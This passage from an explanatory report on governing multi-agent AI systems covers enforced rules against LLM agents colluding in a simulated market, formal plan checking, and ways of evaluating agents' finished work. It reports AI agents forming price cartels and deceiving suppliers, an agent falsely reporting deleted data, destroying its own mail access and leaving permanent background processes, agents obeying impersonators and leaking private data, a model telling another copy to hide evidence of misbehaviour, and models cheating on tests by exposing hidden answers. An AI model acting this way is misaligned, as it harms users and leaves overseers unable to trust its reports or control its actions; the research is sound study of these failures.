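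Giving everyone the same model would remove this inequality, but one party could still know more than the other about the item or its usual price. Sellers whose agents all used the same model might also find it easier to keep prices high together, a form of collusion researchers have tested in a simulated market.

Fixed prices avoid the problem because they leave nothing to bargain over. The trade publication Practical Ecommerce mentions fixed prices when it doubts that online sellers with better agents would earn significantly more. In Chatterjee and Samuelson's example, a fixed price halfway along the scale achieves 75% of the possible gains, compared with 84% for their auction. If the seller sets the price to maximise its own profit, the total is again 75%, but the seller receives two-thirds of it on average. Bargaining could therefore raise the total by about 9 percentage points in this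 example, but each person's share could then depend on the quality of their agent.

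## Making agents keep rules in a simulated market

Sellers can keep prices high together without exchanging a message. If each can see how much the others produce, they can all learn that producing less is more profitable. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rules could prevent this among language-model agents. Telling the agents not to collude made little difference on average. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without any rules, and in 5.6% when separate software monitored the market and fined the agents.

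### How two firms can divide a market

The agents ran firms in a *Cournot market*, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on their total output. The market had two firms and two products, A and B, and each firm could make up to 100 units a round.

The experiment was based on a 2024 study by Lin, Ojha and colleagues, whose figures provide a simple example. The price of each product in dollars is:

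price = 100 − (total quantity / 2)

Firm 1 can make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, while firm 2's costs are reversed. If they compete, each makes about 47 units of the product that is cheaper for it to make and 27 of the other. This is the *Cournot–Nash equilibrium*, where neither firm can increase its profit by changing only its own quantities. Both products sell for about $63, and each firm makes a profit of about $1,444 a round.

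If each firm makes only its cheaper product, its most profitable quantity is 60 units. These sell for $70 each, so the firm earns $1,800 a round, about $356 more than before. Buyers pay more and get fewer goods.

Either firm could break this arrangement for a quick profit. If firm 1 also made 20 units of B, the price of B would fall to $60. Firm 1 would earn an extra $200 and firm 2 would lose $600. But firm 2 would probably respond by making A, and the firms would be competing again. Firm 1 would then lose $356 in every later round. A firm that expects many more rounds therefore has a reason to keep to its own product, even without an agreement.

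Lin and colleagues found that agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 divided the market in this way. In all ten reported runs with these costs, the firm with the lower cost almost completely took over its product. The agents could not communicate, and nobody had told them to collude.

### A written ban and an enforced rule

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used three newer models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In some runs both firms used the same model, and in others they used different ones, which gave six pairings. Each pairing played 15 runs under each of three conditions, or 90 runs per condition. The agents saw up to 30 rounds of market history and kept notes for themselves. They were told to maximise their firm's long-run profit.

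The first condition had no rules. In the second, the prompt included a notice banning agents from coordinating output, dividing products between firms and restricting production to raise prices. The notice included an explanation that these practices harm consumers and a warning that the agents' decisions might be monitored, but agents that ignored it faced no consequences.

In the third condition, a public rulebook listed the penalties and the evidence that would trigger them. One program, the *Oracle*, used fixed formulas rather than a language model to check the market for four patterns: firms changing output in the same direction at once, firms' quantities staying very similar for several rounds, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. Another program, the *Controller*, applied the penalties and logged each one.

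A firm first received a warning without a fine. If the problem continued, the Controller took 35% of the firm's profit for the round, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum fine of $200. As a last resort, it could suspend the firm from the market for several rounds. A firm could reduce its fines by spreading its production across both products for two consecutive rounds. Before each decision, the agents received a notice with their current status and how to improve it.

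### What enforcement changed

The researchers scored each run from 0, for no evidence of collusion, to 4, for severe collusion. The score is based on how much one firm dominates each product and how much each firm concentrates on one product, both compared with their values at the Cournot–Nash equilibrium. The first measure is the sum of the squared market shares. In the example, it rises from about 0.54 when the firms compete to 1 when they divide the market completely, and this 86% increase is enough for a score of 4.

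| Measure | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs scoring 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs scoring 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average score by 1.28 points compared with no rules. The drop was also 1.28 times the typical spread between runs, which is a large effect. The score fell in all six pairings. A test that treated each pairing as a single observation gave a *p*-value of 0.031, the lowest possible with six pairings.

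The written ban lowered the average score from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast, but the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini. A company that tested the ban with only one model could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about another.

Even with enforcement, the agents did not obey the rules from the start. The Controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It also rejected 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough. Some of the fall in profits came from the fines rather than from lower prices for buyers.

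The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalties. In the enforced condition, the notices also included regular feedback and an instruction to diversify across products, which directly lowers the collusion score. The written ban came with no feedback. The researchers had also tried several versions of the penalties before the main experiment and kept one that worked well. A fourth group that received the same notices but paid no fines would have shown how much the fines added.

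The collusion score also fails to detect firms that collude without dividing products. Suppose each firm in the example makes 30 units of A and 30 of B. Both products sell for $70, as they do when the firms divide the market, and each firm earns $1,500 instead of the competitive $1,444. Buyers are still overpaying, but the score is 0 because the firms share both products equally. The Oracle might notice that the firms' quantities stay too similar.

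Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to satisfy fixed thresholds without competing properly. They also note that their market had only two firms and left out contracts, private information and new competitors. They recommend tests with three or more firms and with agents that can talk to each other.

### When a penalty deters

A firm that cares only about profit will obey a rule if breaking it costs more on average than it gains:

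chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from breaking the rule

In the example, a firm gains $356 a round by dividing the market. If the penalty is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 30%, the expected cost is $300, so collusion is still profitable. At 40%, the expected cost is $400, which is more than the gain. The table shows the same calculation for the three levels of fine in the experiment.

| Fine level | Fine on a profit of $1,800 | Chance of detection needed |
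|---|---|---|
| 35% | $630 | About 56% |
| 75% | $1,350 | About 26% |
| 100% | $1,800 | About 20% |

The gain from dividing the market and the penalty for it have to be compared over the same period. In runs where the Controller acted, its first warning or fine took effect in about the fifth round on average. A firm that had divided the market for five rounds would have gained about $1,778, so even a fine of $1,800 that was sure to be imposed would barely cancel the gain. Since the first step is only a warning with no fine, the rules deter a firm mainly through the fines it expects later.

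False alarms weaken a penalty because honest firms then pay it too. What matters is how much more likely a guilty firm is to pay than an innocent one:

(chance of fining a guilty firm − chance of fining an innocent firm) × penalty ≥ gain

With a penalty of $1,000, a 40% chance of catching a guilty firm is enough to deter collusion if the monitor never fines an innocent one. If it wrongly fines innocent firms 10% of the time, honesty saves a firm only $300 on average, and collusion becomes profitable again. A more sensitive monitor can fine more innocent firms without deterring collusion any better. If it catches 60% of guilty firms but also fines 30% of innocent ones, honesty still saves a firm only $300 on average.

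False alarms can also discourage useful behaviour. Firm 1 has good reason to make more A than B, because A costs it less. If the monitor fines the firm for this, the firm may make more B just to look innocent. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore set their thresholds to keep false alarms low and accepted that the Oracle would miss some collusion in the early rounds.

The formula assumes that agents can estimate the chance of detection and act on it. Language models do not always follow their incentives. Albayaydh and Zhao found that Llama 3.1 agents bid too much or too little in a second-price auction. A penalty that would deter a perfectly rational firm may therefore fail to deter a particular model, so it is worth testing on the models that will face it.

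### Electronic institutions and the computerised fish market

The rulebook and its two programs are a recent version of an *electronic institution*, a set of rules for agents and the software that applies them. Designers specify the roles agents can take, the moves each role allows at each stage, and the obligations those moves create. *Governing Governance* treats institutions as a form of top-down control over agents, which does not depend on how the agents were built.

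In the 1990s, Noriega, Sierra and colleagues in Barcelona built a well-known simulated market based on the fish auction in Blanes, Spain. Sellers' agents registered their fish, and buyers' agents opened a line of credit before entering the auction. The auctioneer called falling prices until a buyer accepted one. The winner had to pay before leaving the market.

Buyers' agents could act only through an interface that the market supplied. The interface passed on a bid only if it was valid at that moment, so an agent could not bid before the auctioneer had called a price or after the fish had been sold. The designers could prevent these bids without knowing how a buyer's agent worked or whether it was honest.

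Other rules relied on punishment. If a buyer stopped the count but did not have enough credit, the market fined it and restarted the auction at a higher price. A buyer that could not pay the fine had to leave.

The companion paper *Institutional AI* (2026), by Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, describes two later tools that made such institutions easier to build. Designers used ISLANDER to specify roles and protocols, and AMELI then ran the institution, relayed the agents' interactions and applied the sanctions.

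A program can check an obligation only if someone has written it in a precise form. In a small trading example, *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018) states a buyer's duty to pay as must(Buyer, Pay, PayForm), where the last term is the form of payment. The seller has a matching duty to hand over the goods. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) gives a reason to state such duties explicitly: two markets can use identical messages but differ in who owns what and who owes what to whom.

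### Blocking an action or punishing it

*Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) distinguishes between communication that is possible, allowed and forbidden. An agent can send a message that a rule forbids and face the consequences, unless the software blocks the message.

Blocking is the better choice when the software can detect a bad action in advance and the harm would be hard to undo. For example, a payment program can reject any payment that would exceed the budget, so nobody has to recover the money later. Blocking also works on agents that do not respond to penalties.

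Collusion is harder to block because no single action is wrong. Making 60 units of A is legal, and a firm might do it for innocent reasons. Collusion shows only in the pattern of both firms' decisions over several rounds. The market could require every firm to make at least 25 units of each product, but this would also force an honest firm to make goods it produces inefficiently.

Punishment also allows for exceptions. In the office move, the landlord lets movers use the goods lift only after 6 p.m. If a pipe bursts at 4 p.m., the company may prefer to use the lift early to rescue its servers and pay a fine. Software that locked the lift until 6 p.m. would prevent this, unless its designers had included an emergency override.

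Neither approach works outside what the software controls. The fish market's interface could reject an invalid bid, but it could not prevent two buyers from agreeing elsewhere not to compete. A fine has little effect on an agent whose owner can abandon it and return under a new name.

### Checking a plan before the agents act

If agents announce their plans, software can look for dangerous combinations before anyone acts. Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems*, tested this on assembly tasks for a group of robots. GPT-5 read a description of the product, divided the work into tasks and assigned them to the robots. A checker then compared the plan with safety rules written in temporal logic, the kind of formal language that Allegrini and colleagues used for A2A.

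In the simplest scenario, two robots carried a gear and a pin to a shared assembly station. One safety rule required a robot to move the pin before another moved the gear. With *G* for moving the gear and *P* for moving the pin, the rule is:

¬*G* U *P*

The symbol ¬ means "not" and U means "until", so the formula means "the gear does not move until the pin moves". It also requires the pin to move eventually, so a plan that never moves the pin also breaks the rule. Another type of rule prevents two events from happening at the same time, such as two robots placing parts at the station.

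The checker explored every order in which the planned tasks could start and finish. If one of these orders broke a rule, the checker gave GPT-5 the rule and the sequence of events that broke it. GPT-5 then had up to five attempts to repair the plan. The researchers ran each of three scenarios 20 times and measured the share of safety rules that the final plans satisfied.

| Robots, parts and rules | Rules satisfied without checker | Rules satisfied with checker | Average repair attempts | Checking time |
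|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 2 | 50% | 92.5% | 1.8 | 0.10 seconds |
| 3, 4 and 3 | 75.93% | 91.67% | 2.2 | 1.53 seconds |
| 4, 6 and 4 | 50% | 86.25% | 3.9 | 25.46 seconds |

Without the checker, GPT-5 broke many of the safety rules, even though it had them in ordinary language. The checker improved the results in every scenario, although some of the improvement may have come from giving GPT-5 more attempts. The results stayed below 100% because GPT-5 sometimes misinterpreted the feedback or failed to find a safe repair. The factory could still refuse to run the plans that failed, since the checker had found the violations.

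A plan that passes is safe only under the rules the checker has. Lim and colleagues used a language model to translate safety requirements into formulas and assumed that a human expert had confirmed each translation. The confirmation matters because a dangerous plan can pass if the formula is wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, calls specification the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8–34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

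### Why more agents make checking harder

In the simplest factory scenario, each robot could be idle, moving to a part, picking it up, carrying it or placing it. Two robots with five states each have 25 possible combinations, three have 125 and four have 625. Ten would have almost 10 million. The checker also had to track each rule, and it repeated its search for every one. It explored 170 combinations in the smallest scenario and 14,618 in the largest, which had only twice as many robots.

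Checking each robot separately would be much faster, but it would miss collisions between robots that arrive at the station together. Lim and colleagues therefore gave one controller a view of the whole plan, but they expect a single controller to become impractical in a large factory. They suggest dividing the factory into parts and checking each part, which works only if the rules that apply between parts are also checked.

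Agents based on language models are harder still to verify because they do not have a short list of states. Their next action can depend on any text in their context, including messages from other agents. Dantas and colleagues note that these agents' plans come from a random process and may have no fixed end. A checker can approve one plan, but the agent's next plan may still be unsafe.

Software can also monitor agents while they work and block unsafe actions. In a study the review describes, agents used tools to handle transactions. The software blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the *verifier tax*. The finding comes from a single study, and they give seven of the review's nine main claims their lowest rating for certainty.

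### Price agreements between vending machines

The agents in the Cournot market could not communicate, but those in Vending-Bench Arena can email each other. In this simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, each model runs a vending machine in the same location and tries to make as much money as possible in a year. Futurism reported that in an early test, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3.

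A test in July 2026 showed that such agreements can be fragile. According to Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once its competitors had agreed. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so Opus matched the new price. Sol then asked the simulated management to punish Opus for breaking the agreement.

The management accepted complaints but never acted on them, so there was no chance of a penalty. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six runs and broke 11 agreements. It also tried to enforce cartels itself, by offering competitors wholesale discounts if they kept retail prices up and threatening a price war if they refused. Like a regulator, a cartel must make cheating unprofitable, or its members will cheat.

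Results differ between models. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of a separate business simulation, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion between the three newer models in four Arena games, but all three deceived their suppliers. The runs were few and the opponents differed, so these results do not show a reliable trend. The models in the July test also knew they were in a simulation, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that they might behave differently in a real business.

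### Teaching agents the purpose of a rule

Some developers would rather train agents to understand why a rule exists than write a rule for every case. In the published constitution for its Claude models, for example, Anthropic generally favours good judgement over strict rules and explains its reasons for the rules it does include. An agent that understands that competition protects buyers should see that making 30 units of each product to keep the price at $70 is as harmful as dividing the market, even if the rulebook mentions only division. It should also recognise when a firm specialises for an innocent reason.

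The Cournot experiment does not refute this view. The written ban explained that collusion harms consumers, but it appeared only in the prompt, alongside an instruction to maximise profit. Training might have a stronger and more lasting effect. Still, the experiment suggests that an agent told the reason for a rule may still break it when doing so is profitable.

The main objection to relying on training is that outsiders cannot easily tell why an agent obeys. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* compares the reasoning of two models that declined to collude. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains, while Claude Opus 4.8 wrote that collusion was risky and probably against the rules. An agent with the second motive may collude once it believes nobody is watching. An agent's written reasoning also may not reveal its real motive.

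A company also cannot choose how its competitors train their agents. It may trust its own agent's judgement, but it needs protection from an agent that has learned different values or whose owner wants it to cheat. External rules apply to both agents, and anyone can inspect the rulebook and the log of penalties.

Developers can combine both methods by strictly limiting the actions that software can recognise and training agents for cases the rules leave out. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest also training agents on the institution's own records of warnings, fines and recoveries. This might teach agents to compete, but it might also teach them how much collusion the monitor fails to detect. Developers could test this by switching off the monitor without telling the agents and checking whether they still compete.

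## Judging task completion in recorded agent runs

The software that policed the Cournot market could read each firm's output directly. An evaluator of finished work usually has less information, and often starts from a report by the agent that did the work. In A2A, for example, the remote agent alone decides when to mark a task as *completed*. Researchers can check such reports against *traces*, the full records of agents' messages, actions and results.

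Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent systems. Almost a quarter of the failures they found concerned verification: an agent stopped too early, nobody checked the work properly, or the check gave the wrong answer.

### How the researchers classified failures

The tasks included programming, mathematics and general assistance. One of the systems, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as programmer and reviewer. Another, AG2, lets agents solve problems through conversation.

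Six experts read an initial set of 150 traces without a list of expected failures, described what had gone wrong and grouped similar problems. Annotators then labelled the same traces independently, discussed their disagreements and rewrote unclear definitions. This produced a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in three classes.

The researchers measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa:

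kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that annotators agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. The annotators reached 0.88, which is high. If they would agree on half the labels by chance alone, they would have to agree on 94% to reach 0.88.

Reading every trace by hand would have taken too long, so a language model labelled the full collection. Its kappa with the human annotators was 0.58, or 0.77 when its prompt included labelled examples. It agreed with the annotators less closely than they agreed with each other, and its mistakes affect the shares in the table.

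| Class | Share of failures | Most common modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task description (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Wrong check (9.1%), missing or incomplete check (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

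"Misalignment" here means that agents fail to coordinate with one another, not that their goals differ from those of their principals. One run can contain several failures, so the percentages do not show how many runs failed. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes earlier figures, from just over 200 traces, in which verification accounted for 21.3%.

### Three ways to get verification wrong

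The network installation in the office move could fail in each of these ways. The installer's agent might stop after connecting forty of the sixty desks. It might connect all sixty but test only the desks in one room. Or it might test every socket for power, which does not show whether the desk is online.

The third failure is the hardest to notice because the record shows a passed check. In one example from ChatDev, the agents wrote a chess program and the reviewer approved it after superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled. Nobody had tested whether the program followed the rules of chess.

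The three failures need different remedies. An agent that stops early needs a list of conditions to meet before it can finish. A missing check can become a compulsory step. A wrong check needs a better test, and more checks of the same kind will not help. Better verification would not prevent the other failures, though it could stop some from reaching the customer. Cemri and colleagues argue that many problems begin earlier, in the task description or the way the agents work together.

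### What the repairs gained

Cemri and colleagues tried two kinds of repair on ChatDev and AG2. They improved the instructions, for example by adding a verification section to AG2's prompt, and they reorganised the work. In the reorganised ChatDev, the agents repeated their reviews until a senior agent confirmed that they had dealt with every objection, or until they reached a limit. In AG2, the researchers divided the work between a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation.

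| System and task | Original | Better instructions | Reorganised work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, short functions | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, mathematics | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, mathematics | 84.25% | 89.0% | 88.83% |

The largest gain was on small programs, but those percentages correspond to 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32, so part of the gain could be due to chance. Even the best version of ChatDev failed on most of these programs. On the other tasks, the repairs gained about one to five percentage points.

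The traces came from models such as GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, which are now several generations old. The shares may therefore differ for current agents, but newer work still finds some of the same failures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that estimated probabilities one after another. In one case, the later agents gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another, agents that criticised each other's answers abandoned a minority view that was correct.

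These are individual cases, so they do not show how common the failures are. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies many more conversations, but only ones that ended in a wrong answer. Without comparing these with successful conversations, a developer cannot tell which faults make failure more likely and which are harmless.

### False reports of success in a live trial

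Benchmarks usually give agents one task and a fixed test. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes a less controlled trial of six agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging, memory and tools. Four used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

Each agent had its own virtual computer, an email account and access to Discord, a group chat service. It could run any command on its computer and change its own instructions. Each agent also had an *owner*, who had set it up and had authority over it. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

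The setup did not follow OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people message an agent directly. The researchers wanted to find out which failures were possible, not how often they happened. They documented eleven cases, most of them failures, and in three of these an agent called Ash gave a misleading report of its work.

In the first, a researcher who was not Ash's owner emailed it a made-up password and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset the email program on its own computer, which destroyed its own access to the mailbox, and reported that the secret was gone. The owner then looked at the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there.

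Another researcher complained that Ash had named him in a public post and told Ash to delete what it knew about him. Ash removed the names from its memory files and said that the record was gone. This was true only of the files. The conversation was still in Ash's context, and in a separate chat it admitted that it knew who he was.

In the third case, a researcher asked Ash to keep checking a file. Ash started two background programs that would run forever and said the setup was complete. It did roughly what the researcher asked, but it turned a short task into a permanent use of the owner's computer. A test of whether the monitoring worked would have passed, so to catch the problem the evaluator would also have had to check what else had changed.

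All three reports came from one agent running on Kimi K2.5, so they are weak evidence about other models. But they show that an agent can claim success in an orderly report with a plausible explanation, even when a quick check of the mailbox or the list of running programs would contradict it.

### Completing a task for the wrong person

In other cases, Ash or another agent complied with requests from people who had no right to make them. A researcher who was not Ash's owner told Ash that he urgently needed to trace a lost email. Ash sent him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused to give out its owner's social security number, but when asked for the whole email containing it, the agent forwarded the email with the number, bank details and medical information included.

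One researcher changed his Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. In their existing channel, Ash noticed that the account's permanent identifier did not match. But when he opened a new private channel, Ash accepted the name, deleted its memory files and gave him administrative access. After the two weeks, a researcher pretended to be the owner again and persuaded Ash to send a defamatory warning about an invented person to all its email contacts.

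Ash also agreed to co-write a "constitution" for the chat server with a researcher, who kept the ability to edit it. The researcher later added special days on which agents had to behave in certain ways. Ash refused these instructions about half the time but eventually complied with all of them after he reworded them. It tried to persuade other agents to shut down and removed people from the server.

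An evaluator that compares each result with the request would accept most of this work. It also needs to confirm who made the request and whether that person was authorized to make it, and a display name is poor evidence of either.

The agents resisted some attacks. One refused to pass on harmful instructions hidden in encoded text and in an image, and it rejected more than 14 versions of a message with fake tags indicating special authority. Ash refused to forge the sender of an email. A third agent refused to alter stored emails, though it had the technical means.

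### What an imperfect evaluator lets through

Suppose agents submit 100 pieces of work and 60 are complete. An evaluator accepts 95% of the complete ones and 10% of the incomplete ones, which comes to 57 complete submissions and 4 incomplete ones. About 6.6% of the 61 accepted submissions are incomplete, and the evaluator has rejected 3 complete ones.

The same evaluator's acceptances are less reliable when the agents succeed less often. If only 20 of the 100 submissions are complete, it accepts 19 of these and 8 of the 80 incomplete ones. About 30% of the accepted work is then incomplete, although the evaluator's error rates have not changed. A customer cannot tell how far to trust an acceptance without some idea of how often the agents succeed.

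Errors also add up when a job has several parts. In the original example, an accepted submission is complete with a probability of 57/61, or about 93.4%. If a job has five independent subtasks and all of them pass, the chance that all five are complete is:

(57/61)⁵ ≈ 0.71

Almost three jobs in ten would therefore contain at least one unfinished part, even though every part had passed.

A second evaluator can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first's. With the same error rates, it would accept on average only 0.4 of the 4 incomplete submissions that the first accepted, and the chance that all five subtasks are complete would rise to about 96%. But the two evaluators together would reject about 6 of the 60 good submissions instead of 3. If the second evaluator misses the same kinds of problems as the first, it may accept the same 4 incomplete submissions, and the customer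 would gain nothing.

Repeated attempts cause the opposite problem. If an evaluator accepts incomplete work 10% of the time, and its decision varies at random between attempts, an agent that can submit the same unfinished work seven times has a 52% chance of passing at least once. Limiting the number of attempts or refusing unchanged work reduces this risk.

### Choosing an evaluator

An *executable test* runs the work and checks the result, as when the company tries to connect from each desk. It is easy to repeat and does not depend on how well the agent describes its work. But a test covers only what its author thought to check, and it can contain mistakes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, whose developers found flaws in benchmarks that could misstate agents' performance by up to 100% in relative terms. One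 benchmark they examined counted an empty reply as a success.

Faulty tests can also reject good work. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks that Kim and colleagues also used, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed, so this figure doesn't describe the whole set.

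A *model judge* is a language model that reads the work and decides whether it meets the requirements. It can assess things that are hard to test, such as whether a report answers the question. Its main weakness is that it may respond to features unrelated to quality. Yulai Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that some model judges accepted answers consisting only of a colon or a stock opening such as "Thought process:". A judge that compares two submissions may also favour one because of its position, as the shopping agents did with the first product in a list. The model that labelled Cemri and colleagues' traces became more reliable when it had examples, so a judge probably needs examples and regular comparison with human decisions.

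A *second agent* can do more than a judge because it can use tools to inspect the result. It could have opened the mailbox and found the email that Ash reported deleting. However, two agents can make the same mistake. In Shapira and colleagues' trial, two agents received an email from a stranger who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both rightly rejected the claim, but they confirmed the owner's identity by messaging that same account. A thief using the account would have given the same answer. The agents then treated each other's agreement as extra evidence.

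A second agent may also help hide a problem. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reports that OpenAI saw GPT-5.6 Sol try to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This risk is lower when the evaluator runs on a different model and reports to a different principal.

The customer knows best what the work was for. But customers may lack the time or skill to inspect it, and some faults appear only later. They can also fail to notice a poor result. In Project Deal, for example, volunteers rated the deals their weaker agents made as no less fair than those their stronger agents made. A customer who has not yet paid may also have a reason to reject good work.

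*Holding the payment* gives the supplier a reason to finish. The customer pays the fee to a third party, which releases it when the work passes. Suppose a carrier's fee is £500, the job costs it £300 to do properly, and a fake delivery note costs £20. With the evaluator from the example, honest work passes 95% of the time and earns the carrier £175 on average, while a fake passes 10% of the time and earns £30. If the evaluator accepted half of all fakes, faking would earn £230, more than honest work. Holding the payment therefore depends on an accurate evaluator. It also makes the supplier wait for its money, and if the customer alone decides whether the work passes, the customer can take the work and refuse to pay.

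For important work, it makes sense to combine methods that fail for different reasons. The company could release most of the carrier's fee once an automatic test shows that the servers respond, and the rest after a week without complaints. A proof of execution, one aim of ARIA's Scaling Trust programme, could add evidence that a particular program ran, but not that its result was what the customer wanted.

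### Three scores for one model

METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 show how much can depend on the definition of success. METR gives models programming tasks and estimates their *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long it takes a person (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

GPT-5.6 Sol often passed tests by breaking the rules, and METR detected more of this than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

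| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three. METR normally counts cheating as failure, as a customer would want, since a program that only defeats its tests is useless. This rule may be too strict as a measure of ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating avoids that problem but removes most of the evidence about long tasks. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so a few decisions about cheating can change the estimate greatly.

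METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, and it notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A customer's agent could therefore reduce cheating by stating which shortcuts are forbidden, but it should still keep the tests and expected answers where the contractor cannot reach them.

### How errors spread without a checker

When agents divide a job, one agent can build on another's mistake. Kim and colleagues, most of them at Google, measured this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group. *Independent* agents worked separately, and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In *centralised* groups, one agent assigned the work and checked the results. *Decentralised* groups debated their answers, and *hybrid* groups had both a central agent and direct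 contact between the others.

| Arrangement | Average success | Error amplification in traces | Extra reasoning turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 0% |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 58% |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 263% |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 285% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 515% |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the text in the traces, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. It does not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. They failed on 63% of tasks, only 1.18 times the single agents' rate of 53.4%. Centralised groups failed about as often as single agents. After Kim and colleagues accounted for other differences, such as the groups' efficiency, error amplification no longer had a statistically significant effect on success.

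The central agent still reduced some kinds of error. Agents overlooked earlier information in 15.8–25.2% of cases at baseline but only 8.3% in centralised groups. Groups also introduced a new kind of error, in which agents misread each other's messages or disagreed about who was doing what. This happened in 1.8% of cases in centralised groups and 12.4% in hybrid ones, which had more channels to track.

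The comparison may exaggerate the value of a central checker, because the independent groups had no check. Even a simple vote among their answers might have removed some mistakes. The decentralised groups also had no central checker, and their average success rate was slightly higher than the centralised groups'.

### When one agent does better

Averaged over all the benchmarks, groups performed 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the results varied widely between tasks. On financial analysis, centralised groups succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for single agents, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could study company filings while another read the news and a third looked at the effects on operations, without any of them having to wait for the others.

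Every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on planning tasks from the game Minecraft. A single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the item. A centralised group split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, although only the crafting needed to be done separately. All the arrangements had the same limit on total text, so every message between agents left less room for reasoning.

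Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended not to help once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. This threshold fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in their programming and command-line tests. But each combination had only 20 tasks, and the statistical evidence for the threshold weakened when the researchers allowed for similarities between results from the same benchmark. Developers can reasonably use the threshold as a starting point for their own comparisons, but they shouldn't treat it as a fixed limit.

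They estimate that, with a fixed budget, each agent has too little capacity left for reasoning once a group grows beyond three or four. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a higher number for groups building web applications, which used the least text per agent with about eight agents. However, a group can use little text per agent and still deliver an application that does not work.

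## Settling conflicting tasks when three agents share one server

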